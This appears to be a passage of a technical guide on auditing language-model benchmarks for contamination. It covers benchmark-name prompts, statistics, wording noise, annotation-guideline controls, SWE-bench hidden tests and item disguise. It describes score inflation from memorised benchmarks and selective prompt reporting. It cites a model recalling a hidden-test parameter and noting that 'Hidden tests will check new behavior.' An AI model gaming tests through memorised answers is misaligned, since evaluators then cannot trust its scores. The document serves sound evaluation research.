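The width of the interval depends mostly on how many items change, in either direction. Let d be the share of items whose result differs between two prompts, (b + c)/n, and let δ be the true effect, with both written as fractions. To have an 80% chance of detecting the effect with a 95% interval, the auditor needs roughly:

n ≈ 7.84 × (d − δ²) / δ²

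The constant is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 comes from the 95% interval and 0.84 from the 80% chance. For an effect of one point, δ is 0.01.

| Share of items that change | Items needed to detect one point |
|---|---|
| 2% | 1,600 |
| 5% | 3,900 |
| 11.5%, as in the example | 9,000 |
| 30% | 23,500 |

With 1,000 items and the example's rate of change, the smallest effect the auditor could expect to detect is about 3 points. At that rate, the 3,684 sentences in CoNLL-2003's test set, used as one item each, would still be too few to detect a one-point effect. For many benchmarks, a one-point effect of the name is too small to detect in a single run.

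The share of answers that change between prompts can be high even when the total score barely moves. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) cites several studies in which paraphrases changed individual answers while overall accuracy stayed stable. In *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025), Hua, Tang and colleagues had people judge answers to 50 questions from each of six benchmarks, with each question asked through 12 prompt templates. The verdict was the same under all 12 templates for 73% of the questions overall, but for only 52% on GPQA-Diamond. Two templates would disagree less often than 12, and two prompts that differ only in a name would probably disagree less often still.

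Thakur, An and colleagues (2026), in *The Wording Effect*, reworded the questions themselves and found that this could turn right answers wrong and wrong answers right. One problem in GSM8K gives the thicknesses of four books and asks for the total, 188 mm. The model Phi-4 answered correctly when the question was polite or was set in an artist's studio. When the researchers rewrote it as a series of questions, Phi-4 replied that there wasn't enough information. Phi-4 scored 93.4% on the original GSM8K problems. It answered every version tried correctly for 38.2% of the problems, and at least one version correctly for 99.2%.

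We can infer little from those extremes about a single pair of prompts, because each problem had about 20 versions on average, and every extra version gives the model another chance to get the problem wrong or right. Language models also wrote and checked the rewordings, and nobody measured whether people would agree that every rewording kept the same answer. But the result explains why b and c can both be large when their difference is small.

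A model can give different answers to the same prompt. In Bodner's checks, the main model chose the same top option for 96.8% to 100% of requests when they were repeated unchanged. At 96.8%, 32 answers in 1,000 would differ. An auditor can measure this noise by running the invented-name prompt twice and counting the items whose answers change. If it accounts for much of b and c, averaging several replies per item in each condition helps. The effect is then the mean of the items' differences, and its standard error is the standard deviation of those differences divided by √n.

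### Noise from rewording

If an old score came from a prompt that named the benchmark and a new score came from a different prompt that didn't, the difference between them would include the effect of the rest of the wording. That effect can be as large as any plausible effect of the name.

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) alters questions from six multiple-choice benchmarks without changing their meaning, and measures the gap between the best-scoring and worst-scoring versions for each kind of change. The table gives that gap in percentage points, averaged over the benchmarks, for two commercial models from 2025 and a small open model.

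| Kind of change | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5, minimal reasoning | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 0.44 | 5.66 | 3.23 |
| Added text, such as a persona | 1.56 | 4.75 | 16.59 |
| Added spaces, quotation marks or line breaks at the ends | 3.32 | 1.60 | 21.61 |
| Typos and other changes to words | 6.49 | 9.32 | 9.42 |

Adding irrelevant text is the change most similar to adding a line that names a benchmark. The 4.5 points in the worked example would clearly exceed the effect of such additions for Claude Opus 4.5, but not for GPT-5. Romanou and colleagues ran each prompt once, so the gaps include some sampling noise, and GPT-5's scores might vary less with more reasoning. Bodner found smaller effects. Personas, politeness and capital letters changed the main model's score by no more than 2 points, though the results did not rule out a gain of about one point.

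No single figure for wording noise therefore fits every model, so the auditor has to measure it on the model being tested. The same experiment can include this measurement if the auditor writes about five versions of the whole prompt and combines each with all four first lines. The name's effect is the difference in score between first lines within each version, averaged over the versions. How much that difference varies from version to version shows whether the effect depends on the wording. With 1,000 items, this takes 20,000 short replies.

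Kostiuk and Enevoldsen (2026), in *One prompt is not enough*, used language models to generate about 40 instructions for each of 11 tasks, which is an easy way to get many versions. They gave the models each task's name. An auditor using this method should withhold the benchmark's name, because the models could include it in prompts that are supposed to lack it.

### Many wordings tried, one reported

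Testing several wordings and reporting only the most striking result also risks a false positive. If the name has no effect and an auditor tests 20 independent wordings at the usual 5% significance level, there is a 64% chance that at least one will look significant.

Kostiuk and Enevoldsen found signs of such selection in published scores for embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers for search and similar uses. For most models, the scores on a public leaderboard tended to be above the median score from Kostiuk and Enevoldsen's own instructions. They call this "prompt hacking" and say it need not be deliberate, since a developer may just report the prompt that worked best during development. One model rose from fifth place to third out of six when they gave it its best prompts and left the others with their defaults.

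The same thing happens to anyone who screens many small changes. In *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't*, Gong and Wen (2026) tested 60 combinations of prompt feature and task type. Eleven looked significant on their own, but only two did after correction for the number of tests. In Bodner's study, a screen with no minimum effect size passed 12 of 53 edits that had no content.

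The best protection is to fix the wordings, names, items and main comparison in advance, then report the results for every version. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025), a study of errors in research that uses models to label text, recommends publishing the full distribution of effect sizes and p-values across the models and prompts tried. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) proposes that researchers register a prompt and an analysis, then run them on the first eligible model released afterwards.

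That rule suits this test less well than it suits claims about the world, which shouldn't depend on the model that did the labelling. The test concerns what a particular model has learned about a benchmark, and the next model may have learned more or less. An auditor can get similar protection by developing the prompts on half of the items and running the registered comparison on the other half.

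### Answers that the scoring program can't read

A benchmark's name can change the form of an answer as well as its content. If a prompt names CoNLL-2003, a model may reply with "I-MISC", the tag in the original files, when the scoring program expects "MISC". The name would then seem to lower accuracy. It could also seem to raise accuracy if it leads the model to give a bare label instead of a sentence.

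Hua and colleagues tested how the scoring method affects the variation in accuracy between prompt templates. They ran Gemma-2 on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, with 12 templates. When they scored it by the probabilities it gave the answer options, its accuracy ranged from 25% to 90%, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When another model read the replies and judged whether they were correct, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. Rigid text matching also caused scoring errors, missing correct answers on a reading benchmark. But on MATH, where the scoring software could recognise equivalent expressions, its scores varied about as little as the judge model's.

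Many evaluations count an unreadable reply as an error. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), which tests models on sorting scanned documents into 16 categories, does this explicitly. The policy is reasonable for a score, since discarding unreadable replies would raise the score of a model that gave them on hard items. In a comparison of names, though, it can create an apparent effect. Suppose the model had also answered 25 of the 80 items in b correctly with the invented name, but in a form the program couldn't read. The true b is then 55, the effect falls from 4.5 points to 2.0, and the interval runs from 0.1 to 3.9.

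The auditor should therefore report the rate of unreadable replies separately for each condition. If the rates differ, a person or another model should read the failures without knowing which first line produced them, and the auditor should recalculate the effect with the corrected verdicts. Restricting the analysis to items whose replies the program could read under both names is a useful second check, but those items may be easier than the rest.

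### When the name changes nothing

The right name and the invented name could give the same score for several reasons, only one of which is that the model gains nothing from knowing the benchmark.

The score may be too close to 100% for the right name to raise it much. If a model gets 97% right with the invented name, the right name can add at most 3 points, and only by correcting every error. Meanwhile, any change in the prompt can make some of the many correct answers wrong. In all 12 of the cases where Thakur and colleagues had a model scoring above 60%, rewording lost more correct answers than it gained. A test is more informative if it uses items on which benchmarks' rules disagree, such as adjectives of nationality, chosen before running anything. The model has more room to improve on these items, and convention recall should have its largest effect there.

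The model may also recognise the benchmark without being given its name. If it has memorised a dataset's list of labels, like the models in *Beyond Boundaries*, it can identify the dataset from that list, which appears in all four prompts. The right name would then add no information and would not raise the score, even if recognising the benchmark is worth 10 points compared with a prompt that hides it completely. The four conditions measure only what a stated name adds to the cues already in the prompt.

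A wrong name can help to explain why the right name, "CoNLL-2003", doesn't raise the score. If naming ACE instead lowers the score and moves the answers towards ACE's rules, the model is using the first line and connects names with conventions. This suggests that it was already following CoNLL-2003's rules without the name, either because it had recognised the benchmark or because it follows those rules by default. If the wrong name also changes nothing, the model may not have learned the rules, may ignore the line, or may give more weight to the other cues.

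The auditor can also calculate the name's effect separately for items whose source the model couldn't name from the sentence and the list of labels in the source-identification test. Stating the name can add more information for these items than for those the model identified. Even if the name has no effect on them, the result isn't conclusive, because the model may recognise a dataset it can't name.

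A model trained with dataset names, like the one Zhou and colleagues built, would make a good positive control for checking that the experiment can find an effect when one exists. Nobody seems to have run the four conditions on such a model. Given the wrong name, its answers should change most for labels like FACILITY, whose definitions conflict between datasets. If they don't, something is probably wrong with the prompts or the scoring.

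A null result should be reported with its confidence interval. If the interval for the right name minus the invented name runs from −0.8 to 0.9 points, the auditor can report that stating the name in this prompt changed the score by less than a point either way. If it runs from −3 to 3, the experiment was too small to support a firm conclusion. Neither result shows how much the model gains from the cues that remain in every version of the prompt.

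## Testing whether the gain comes from remembered labelling rules

A model that scores several points higher with the right benchmark name than with an invented one may have recalled the benchmark's labelling rules or the answers to particular items. One way to tell which is to put the annotation guidelines in every prompt, so that the model no longer has to remember the rules, and see whether the name still helps.

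If the gain vanishes when the prompt includes the labelling rules, the dataset's name probably helped by leading the model to recall those rules. If the gain persists, the model may be recalling rules that the guidelines leave out, recalling specific test items, or responding to being tested at all, although the invented name should already account for most of that last effect. No published study appears to have run the whole experiment, but several have tested the effect of adding the rules.

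### Adding the guidelines to every prompt

Each item needs four prompts: the right name and the invented name, each with and without the guidelines. The earlier hypothetical example of 1,000 items could continue like this:

| | Invented name | Right name | Effect of the name |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidelines | 78.5% | 83.0% | 4.5 points |
| Guidelines | 84.0% | 84.5% | 0.5 points |

The figure that matters is how much the name's effect shrinks:

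drop = (83.0 − 78.5) − (84.5 − 84.0) = 4.0 points

It isn't enough to observe that the 4.5 points are statistically significant and the 0.5 points are not, because two such effects can still be too close to tell apart. The drop needs its own interval. The standard error of the 4.5 points was 1.06. Suppose that, with the guidelines, the model gets 30 items right only with the right name and 25 only with the invented one, which gives a standard error of 0.74. If the two effects are unrelated across items, then:

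SE = √(1.06² + 0.74²) = 1.29 points

The 95% interval for the drop runs from about 1.5 to 6.5 points. An auditor who has saved every result should calculate the drop for each item and use the standard deviation of those drops, which accounts for any correlation between the effects. The drop is usually harder to measure than the name's effect, so the control needs more items than the comparison of names did. The guidelines may also raise the score so close to 100% that the name cannot raise it further.

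The guidelines can also reveal the benchmark, because a model that was trained on them may recognise their wording. Adding the benchmark's name would then make no difference even if the original gain came from remembered answers, and the auditor would wrongly conclude that it came from remembered rules. The auditor should therefore remove the name from the guidelines, reword them, and replace any examples taken from the dataset. Those examples are a risk in themselves, since *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) points out that guidelines may contain explicit pairs of data and labels. The auditor can then repeat the source-identification test with the rewritten guidelines in the prompt to check whether they still reveal the benchmark.

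### How much the written rules are worth

*Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation* (Kim, Kim and Aizawa, 2026) tested models on three sets of biomedical abstracts, with and without the guidelines the human annotators had used. Both prompts listed the entity types and the output format, and the printed template doesn't name a dataset. The table gives the F1 scores on 100 documents from each dataset, first without and then with the guidelines.

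| Model | NCBI Disease | BC5CDR | BioRED |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.46 → 0.73 | 0.80 → 0.85 | 0.74 → 0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.40 → 0.63 | 0.68 → 0.76 | 0.61 → 0.67 |
| DeepSeek | 0.31 → 0.55 | 0.58 → 0.64 | 0.45 → 0.53 |

The guidelines helped most on NCBI Disease, which has the least intuitive labels. In "Diastrophic dysplasia is an autosomal recessive disease", the first two words are a Specific Disease and the last three are a Disease Class. A disease name that describes another noun gets a third label, Modifier. A doctor who had never seen the guidelines would have no reason to label the text this way. BC5CDR labels only chemicals and diseases, so there is less to explain. Kim and colleagues likewise attribute the low scores to a mismatch with the benchmark's conventions rather than to gaps in the models' knowledge.

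These gains also suggest how much a benchmark's name could raise a model's score by triggering recall of the written guidelines. If the name "NCBI Disease Corpus" led GPT-5 to recall all of the guidelines, its F1 might rise by about 27 points. On BioRED, perfect recall would add only about 2 points, which most tests would not detect. An auditor testing for recall of labelling conventions should therefore first measure how much the guidelines add, then choose a benchmark where they add a lot.

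If a model already knows a dataset's labelling rules, writing them in the prompt should add little. *GoLLIE*, which describes an early attempt to train a model to follow guidelines, provides good evidence of this. The researchers trained one model with each label's definition written into the prompt as a comment in Python code, and a second model on the same data without the definitions. On datasets that neither model had trained on, the definitions raised average F1 from 42.3 to 55.3. On the datasets that both had trained on, the model with definitions averaged 73.0 and the one without averaged 73.3. The second model had evidently learned the rules from the labelled examples.

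This pattern came from comparing two trained models, whereas the control tests for it by comparing prompts for a single finished model. The prompts also didn't name the datasets, so the second model must have used the labels and the text to infer which rules to apply.

*GoLLIE* tried to prevent its own model from doing the same and ignoring the definitions. During training, it shuffled the labels, left some out, reworded the definitions and sometimes replaced a label's name with a placeholder such as LABEL_1. These precautions mattered less than expected. Omitting the placeholders lowered the score by 0.7 points, which could easily be chance, while omitting the example entities that went with each definition lowered it by 5.4.

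### Checking that the model follows the guidelines

The control works only if the model applies the rules in its prompt. If it does not apply them, the dataset's name may still help because the model still relies on its memory. Small models seem especially unlikely to apply the rules. In a pilot by Kim and colleagues, adding the guidelines lowered Llama3-8B's F1 from 0.101 to 0.067 and left Gemma3-12B's almost unchanged.

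Mohammadi, Vedula and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Adhere to Label Definitions?*, directly tested whether models follow the label definitions in a prompt by swapping those definitions. In e-SNLI, one of their datasets, the task is to decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. In a swapped prompt, "contradiction" might have the definition of "neutral". They scored the answers against the original labels with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect classification and 0 for guessing.

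GPT-4 scored 0.83 on e-SNLI with the right definitions and an average of 0.74 with swapped ones. This suggests that it did not rely heavily on the definitions it received, contrary to Mohammadi and colleagues' conclusion that models do. With three equally common labels, a model that understood every sentence and followed every swap would average about −0.2, because the scoring would count many of its labels as wrong. At 0.74, GPT-4 was mostly using the words in their ordinary sense. It depended more on the definitions in two specialised tasks, where swapping them cut its score from 0.35 to 0.17 on posts about well-being and from 0.42 to 0.27 on hate speech.

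Compared with no definitions, correct expert definitions raised all four models' scores on hate speech but lowered them on e-SNLI. GPT-4's e-SNLI score fell from 0.86 to 0.80 and Mistral-7B's from 0.57 to 0.32. A likely reason is that the models had learned e-SNLI's popular task so well that the extra text interfered. The control still works despite such a drop, because the guidelines appear with both names and only the difference in score between the names matters. But a rise or fall in score with guidelines doesn't reliably show whether the model is following them.

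A better check is to reverse one rule in the guidelines, for example by having the model mark adjectives of nationality as locations, and count how many of the relevant labels change. If few do, the auditor can't use the control to distinguish remembered rules from remembered answers for that model. A model may refuse to answer if the contradiction is too obvious, as GPT-4 did when Mohammadi and colleagues gave it plainly incorrect definitions for e-SNLI. Newer models that reason before answering probably follow guidelines better. With the guidelines in the prompt, DeepSeek's reasoning model scored 0.55 on NCBI Disease and its ordinary chat model scored 0.29, although some of that gap was also there without guidelines.

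### When a model's own concept matches the benchmark's

The most detailed evidence on whether models remember a benchmark's labelling rules comes from work on toxic language. In *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026) tested nine models on five datasets: two of tweets, and one each of game chat, comments on Fox News stories and forum comments. The datasets define their categories differently. OLID, one of the Twitter datasets, defines offensive language broadly enough to include a friendly tweet with a swear word in it. The other Twitter dataset is about hate speech, and its definition excludes profanity that doesn't target a group.

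Each model labelled 1,000 messages per dataset under several prompts. Average accuracy was 80.3% when the prompt gave only the name of the category, such as "toxic" or "hateful". It was only slightly higher, at 82.0%, with the dataset's own definition, and 80.3% with definitions borrowed from other datasets. The borrowed definitions still changed how the models labelled messages. With the hate speech definition from the second Twitter set, the share of messages they flagged was about 12 percentage points too low, and with a much broader definition of toxicity in games, it was about 13 points too high.

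One borrowed definition, from the Fox News dataset, averaged 82.6%, more than the datasets' own definitions. This is less surprising given that its average excludes the Fox News comments, for which the definition is not borrowed, and that borrowed definitions did worst on those comments. Casanova and colleagues also suggest that the human labels in some datasets may fit another dataset's definition better than the one their annotators supposedly followed.

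To elicit each model's existing definitions, the researchers asked it questions like "In your own words, what makes content toxic?" They then measured how close the answer was in meaning to each dataset's definition, averaging the scores from six embedding models. To test for memorization of the messages themselves, they gave a model the first 40% of a message, had it write the rest, and compared the result with the original using three measures, including ROUGE-L.

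The analysis adds a sixth dataset, which brings the total to 54 pairs of model and dataset. Simple correlations would be misleading because a dataset can be both widely copied and hard to label, as the forum comments were. The researchers therefore used partial correlations, which remove the differences between datasets and show whether, within a dataset, models with more of some quality tend to be more accurate.

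| What the researchers measured | Partial correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|
| Match between the model's concept and the dataset's definition | +0.41 |
| Memory of the text, by ROUGE-L | −0.19 |
| Memory of the text, by similarity of words in context | −0.15 |
| Memory of the text, by similarity of overall meaning | −0.16 |

When the prompt included the dataset's definition, the first correlation weakened from 0.41 to 0.25.

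A model whose concept of toxicity matches the benchmark's does better, even on messages it can't recite, and its advantage shrinks once every model is given the definition. Convention recall would produce this pattern. The guidelines control tests for the same shrinkage in the advantage from naming the benchmark.

However, the evidence for this weakening is limited. If the 54 pairs are treated as independent, the 95% intervals are about 0.15 to 0.62 for the first correlation and −0.03 to 0.50 for the second, so the difference could be due to chance. And the correlation rose to 0.62 when the prompt contained four labelled examples and no definition. Examples also convey a dataset's rules, so if the model were simply recalling labelling conventions, they should have weakened the correlation too.

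Even a strong correlation wouldn't show that the models had learned the rules from the benchmarks. "Rude" and "disrespectful" are obvious words for toxic comments, and a model could learn the forum dataset's definition from ordinary writing about online abuse or from its developer's safety training. Casanova and colleagues acknowledge that their findings are correlational and that they can't tell which stage of training produced the concepts. The partial correlations also don't control for differences between models, so a more capable model may be better at both explaining toxicity and labelling it. The prompts they describe contain definitions and category words but no dataset names, so the study doesn't show whether a name would lead a model to use the right concept.

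The lack of a link with text memory also calls for some caution, because the models may have reproduced too little text for differences in memory to show up. In the researchers' error analysis, ROUGE-L was typically only about 0.06. The result is evidence against item recall as an explanation for these scores, but item recall may still matter on benchmarks that models can recite.

Casanova and colleagues also report that prompting corrected only 34.8% of the models' initial errors, and 20.8% of those made with more than 90% confidence. These figures may understate how well prompting can correct errors, because they pool all the later prompts, including those with borrowed definitions. They are still a reason to check that the model follows the prompt before relying on the control.

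### Rules that the guidelines leave out

If the dataset's name still helps a model that follows the guidelines, the guidelines may be incomplete. Human annotators learn a good deal that isn't in the guidelines. New annotators usually label a few documents, compare their labels with the reference labels, and have someone explain the differences. *Repurposing Annotation Guidelines to Instruct LLM Annotators* (2025) argues that the need for this training exposes deficiencies in the guidelines, and that they should be revised to include what the training teaches.

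Kim and colleagues tried to automate this. They compared a model's labels with the reference labels on ten documents, picked the most frequent kind of error, had the model write a rule to prevent it, and repeated the process until the scores stopped improving. For NCBI Disease, one such error involved lists of symptoms. GPT-5 had not marked "microcephaly, mental retardation, and short stature" in a phrase about a family, although each condition was labelled Disease Class in the reference. The new rule fixed this but also made the model mark "copper accumulation", which the annotators had not marked.

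On the 100 test documents, the added rules raised GPT-5's F1 from 0.73 to 0.76 on NCBI Disease and from 0.76 to 0.82 on BioRED. The NCBI Disease gain could be chance (p = 0.08), but the BioRED gain almost certainly isn't. On BioRED, the added rules raised F1 more than the original guidelines did. Ten documents can't show all their habits, so the annotators probably followed other unwritten rules too.

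Guidelines can also be wrong about their own dataset. MultiNERD's guidelines include years under the label TIME, but its annotators didn't mark them. The model in *GoLLIE* marked years as instructed and got an F1 of 3.5 on that label. A model that remembered the data would do better, and the name MultiNERD might well prompt it to ignore the guidelines. The gain from naming the dataset would then persist with the guidelines in the prompt, even though it came from remembering how the dataset was labelled.

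Many unwritten rules concern where a name begins and ends. *NER-D* (Brinner, Cimiano and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 13 German datasets with prompts that briefly describe each label. The researchers point out that such prompts don't specify whether to mark "Mr. Smith" or "Smith", or whether to include "the" in "the European Court", so they scored every answer twice, once requiring an exact match and once accepting near misses. Adding five labelled examples to the prompt raised the exact-match scores more than the scores that accepted near misses.

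| Model | Exact match, no examples → five examples | Near misses accepted, no examples → five examples |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral 8B | 0.430 → 0.470 | 0.607 → 0.626 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 0.481 → 0.542 | 0.624 → 0.663 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.507 → 0.560 | 0.663 → 0.688 |

Brinner and colleagues infer that the examples mainly taught the models the annotators' conventions and helped them less with finding names. An auditor can use the same two scores to test the effect of adding a benchmark's name to the prompt. If the exact score rises and the lenient one hardly changes, the benchmark's name is probably helping the model with boundaries. That fits recall of the conventions, but a model that remembered the labelled sentences would also get the boundaries right.

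The *NER-D* prompt also contains a stated cue, apparently by accident. It tells the model to extract entities according to the "NoSta-D annotation guidelines" without including them. NoSta-D is one of the 13 datasets, but Brinner and colleagues give the same template for all of them, so the prompt has the wrong name for the other twelve. Nobody can tell from the published scores whether this mattered, because there was no run without the phrase. Rerunning the models without it would be an easy version of the comparison of names, and adding the real NoSta-D guidelines would complete the control.

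To check for unwritten rules, an auditor can study the model's errors on the training split, add the missing rules to the guidelines and repeat the test. If the dataset name's effect shrinks again, unwritten rules explain part of it. Some labelling choices follow no rule. Ke, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?*, collected five independent labels for every item in seven datasets, because annotators with the same detailed guidelines can reasonably disagree about borderline cases. If naming the dataset helps a model match the published labels on such cases, the model has probably remembered the items.

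### Function names that only the hidden tests contain

Coding benchmarks also have unwritten rules. SWE-bench checks each fix with hidden tests, some of which require a particular function name or error message that the bug report doesn't mention. *Agentless* (2024) noted this problem in SWE-bench Lite, a smaller selection of the tasks.

OpenAI found more cases in SWE-bench Verified, although engineers had already screened its 500 tasks for fairness. One task comes from pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The bug report describes a diagram generator that ignores type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of value a variable holds. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct fix fails if its function has a different name. Like the label for "German", the function's name is one reasonable choice among several, and nothing in the task shows which one is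 needed to pass.

OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. In 35.5% of them, the tests required details of this kind, and in another 18.8% they checked for features missing from the task description. These were the hardest tasks, so the percentages don't apply to the whole benchmark, but the first group alone makes up about a tenth of it.

A model can pass such tests if it remembers the original fix. On one Django task, the tests require a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the description doesn't explicitly require. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 mentioned the parameter, gave roughly the right Django version for it and added, "Hidden tests will check new behavior." The task was one of 31 that GPT-5.2 solved but OpenAI considered almost impossible. These tasks are worth 6.2 points on the benchmark, but OpenAI doesn't report how many of them the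 model solved from memory.

The `edit_only` case has the same weakness as the toxicity study. Django's release notes describe the parameter, so a model could know about it without having seen SWE-bench. A programmer who knew Django well might think of it unaided. The example shows a model using outside knowledge to meet an unstated requirement, but it doesn't show that the knowledge came from the benchmark, let alone from its name.

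SWE-bench Pro comes closer to giving every model the rules. Its prompts include the bug report, a list of requirements and an interface. *RealSWE* (2026) explains that the requirements cover the behaviour the tests will check, and that the interface gives details such as function names and inputs. *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025) reports that GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 did significantly worse without the requirements and interface. The benchmark's developers attribute this to the models writing more varied solutions, including some valid ones that the tests rejected. The requirements also describe what the code should do, so the drop isn't due to missing function names alone.

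An auditor could apply the control to SWE-bench Verified by adding one sentence to each affected task. For the pylint task, the auditor would add that the solution needs a function called `get_annotation` and where to put it. Suppose a model had passed only when the prompt included the benchmark's name and the item number. If it now passes without them, it had probably failed before because it lacked the function name. If the cue still helps, the model may remember more of the fix than the added sentence provides.

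### Whether the gain counts as inflation

Even if the control works as in the hypothetical example, and the 4.5-point gain from naming the dataset comes from remembered labelling rules, people disagree about whether that gain inflates the score.

Those who call the gain inflation argue that users won't get it, since their prompts don't name a benchmark. Sainz and colleagues also raise a fairness concern, because a model that has seen a dataset's guidelines has an advantage over one that hasn't, especially in tests that provide few or no examples. OpenAI takes a similar view of SWE-bench Verified. It found evidence that models that had seen the tasks in training did better because they knew what the underspecified tests required, and it stopped reporting its scores on the benchmark.

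The opposing argument is that the score without the benchmark's name is the misleading one, because it understates what the model can do. The people who made the reference labels had guidelines and often training. A model given only the names of the labels has to guess what the annotators were told, and the scoring treats a reasonable guess as an error. GPT-5's result on NCBI Disease supports this argument, since the model scored 0.46 without the labelling rules and 0.73 with them. So does SWE-bench Pro, whose developers added the interface to stop the tests from rejecting good code.

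Both arguments are sound, but they assume different claims about what the score means.

| What someone takes the score to show | Prompt that fits the claim | Does a gain from remembered rules inflate the score? |
|---|---|---|
| The model will do well on users' own documents | No name, and the users' own rules if they have any | Yes, unless those rules happen to match the benchmark's |
| The model can label text as the benchmark's annotators did | Guidelines, no name | No, but the guidelines are a fairer way to supply the rules |
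| The model can follow written rules | Guidelines that the model hasn't seen before | Yes, because the model may be using its memory instead |
| One model is better than another at the task | The same guidelines for both | Yes, if only one of them remembers the rules |

A company that wants names extracted from contracts should look at the first row. The 83.0% in the example would mislead it, and the 84.0% that the model gets with the guidelines and an invented name might too, because the guidelines contain the annotators' rules, not the company's. A researcher who wants to replace human annotators on the same project should use the guidelines and can treat the 84.0% as a roughly accurate measure of the model's performance. The 78.5% would understate how well the model does that job.

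Remembered rules distort the claim in every row except the second, and even there the benchmark's name is a poor way to supply them. It helps only models that have learned the rules, and nobody can check which version they learned. Putting the guidelines in the prompt gives every model the rules the annotators had, which answers the main objection of people who think unnamed prompts are unfair. That objection doesn't extend to item recall. The annotators didn't have the answers, so points from remembered answers inflate the score under all four claims.

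## Removing inferred cues and comparing with fresh items

The comparison of names leaves the inferred cues, such as the old Reuters sentence and the list of four labels, in every prompt. To measure how much those cues affect the score, an auditor has to disguise the items so that the model no longer recognises them, without changing the task.

If the score then falls, the model may have been relying on its memory of the benchmark, or the disguise may have made the task harder. The auditor can't tell which from the public items alone, so the test also needs fresh items, which the model can't have seen in training and whose labels follow the same rules.

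### Disguising an item

The lamb sentence could become "UNESCO rejects Danish call to boycott Irish butter". The correct labels are still ORG, MISC and MISC, and a model still needs the same rule about adjectives, but it can no longer copy the labels from a memorised sentence. Each new name should be of the same kind as the old one and about as well known.

The auditor can also rewrite the template, except for the parts the scoring program needs, and rename the labels, as long as both the original and the disguised prompt define their labels.

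Swapping names can change a score for reasons unrelated to the benchmark. Goodarzi, Kagita and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness of Named Entity Replacements for In-Context Learning*, replaced the first names in reasoning problems and tested two open models. The best replacements raised accuracy by 8.0 points on one task, and the worst lowered it by 2.7 on another. The differences were not explained by how common each name was, how many tokens it took up or how surprising it made the prompt. The researchers were looking for the best and worst names, so a typical swap should matter less. An auditor can reduce the risk by averaging results over several random sets of replacement names.

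A model may also recognize disguised items. Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, gave GPT-4o transcripts of companies' earnings calls with the names, numbers, places and dates masked. It identified the furniture maker Ethan Allen and the first quarter of 2018 from one page of generic business language. It also named the company in every Apple, Meta and Microsoft call. An auditor should therefore run the source-identification test on the disguised items before using them. If the model still attributes them to CoNLL-2003 more often than it does other text, some cues remain.

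### The formula

The auditor scores both sets of items in their original and disguised forms, then calculates the difference-in-differences:

DiD = (P_original − P_disguised) − (F_original − F_disguised)

P is the score on public items and F is the score on fresh ones. The second bracket estimates how much the score falls on items the model has no memory of, and the formula subtracts this from the fall on the public items.

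This correction can be large. *CleanScore* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) cites a study of HellaSwag, a benchmark in which the model picks the most plausible ending for a short passage. Models with no known exposure to HellaSwag scored about 21 points lower on paraphrased items than on the originals. Attributing that whole gap to memory would have meant classifying clean models as contaminated.

In a hypothetical example, a model's score falls from 83% to 76% on public items and from 79% to 75% on fresh ones. The difference-in-differences is 7 − 4 = 3 points. Suppose 11.5% of the answers change, as in the comparison of names. With 1,000 public items and 300 fresh ones, the standard errors are 1.05 and 1.94 points. Because the two sets contain different items, the combined standard error is √(1.05² + 1.94²) = 2.2 points, and the 95% interval runs from −1.3 to 7.3. With 1,000 fresh items, it runs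 from about 0.1 to 5.9. The smaller set limits the precision, and it is nearly always the fresh one because somebody has to write and label its items.

The formula holds only if the disguise makes both sets harder by the same amount. Opoku and Banahene allow for a difference by widening the interval by a margin, ρ, on each side. If the disguise could plausibly lower the score on the public items by 2 points more or less than on the fresh ones, ρ is 2 and the interval from 0.1 to 5.9 becomes −1.9 to 7.9, which includes zero. The auditor should choose ρ before seeing the scores.

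The result mostly measures item recall, because convention recall also helps on fresh items and the subtraction removes its effect. To test for convention recall, the auditor can add the guidelines to both forms of the fresh items. If this removes most of the drop in score between the two forms, the cues were probably helping the model remember the rules. If it doesn't, the disguise probably made the task harder.

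### Renaming the contents of a code repository

The most thorough published attempt at a disguise concerns SWE-bench Verified. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, describe a program called SchrodingerRepo that changes each task at four levels:

1. A language model rewords the bug report, and another checks that no requirement is missing.
2. The program renames the project's own files, modules, classes and functions. In Django, for example, QuerySet might become LedgerSuite, and "Query" then becomes "Ledger" in other names too.
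3. It reorders the functions and classes within a file wherever this doesn't affect how the code runs.
4. A language model rewrites the code around the bug so that it does the same thing in a different way, with the bug still present.

A translator program handles the renaming. The model being tested sees only the new names, and the program converts the model's commands back to the original names before running them, so the real project stays unchanged.

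Chen and colleagues checked the third and fourth levels by running each project's tests. They kept a version only if previously passing tests still passed and the tests for the bug still failed. Reviewers also compared 100 random tasks at each level with the originals and confirmed that both versions contained the information needed to fix the bug.

These are good checks that the task is still the same, but not that it is equally hard. A programmer who has never used Django can still infer something about what the class does from the name "QuerySet", whereas "LedgerSuite" is misleading. Some of the drop in score from renaming could therefore come from worse names rather than lost familiarity.

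The table gives the share of the 500 tasks that each model solved.

| Change | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.4-mini | DeepSeek-v4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.6% | 46.8% | 72.8% |
| Bug report reworded | 44.6% | 46.8% | 70.8% |
| Names replaced | 37.2% | 40.4% | 66.8% |
| Code reordered | 43.0% | 43.4% | 72.0% |
| Code near the bug rewritten | 43.4% | 44.6% | 70.0% |
| All four | 36.2% | 35.6% | 66.8% |

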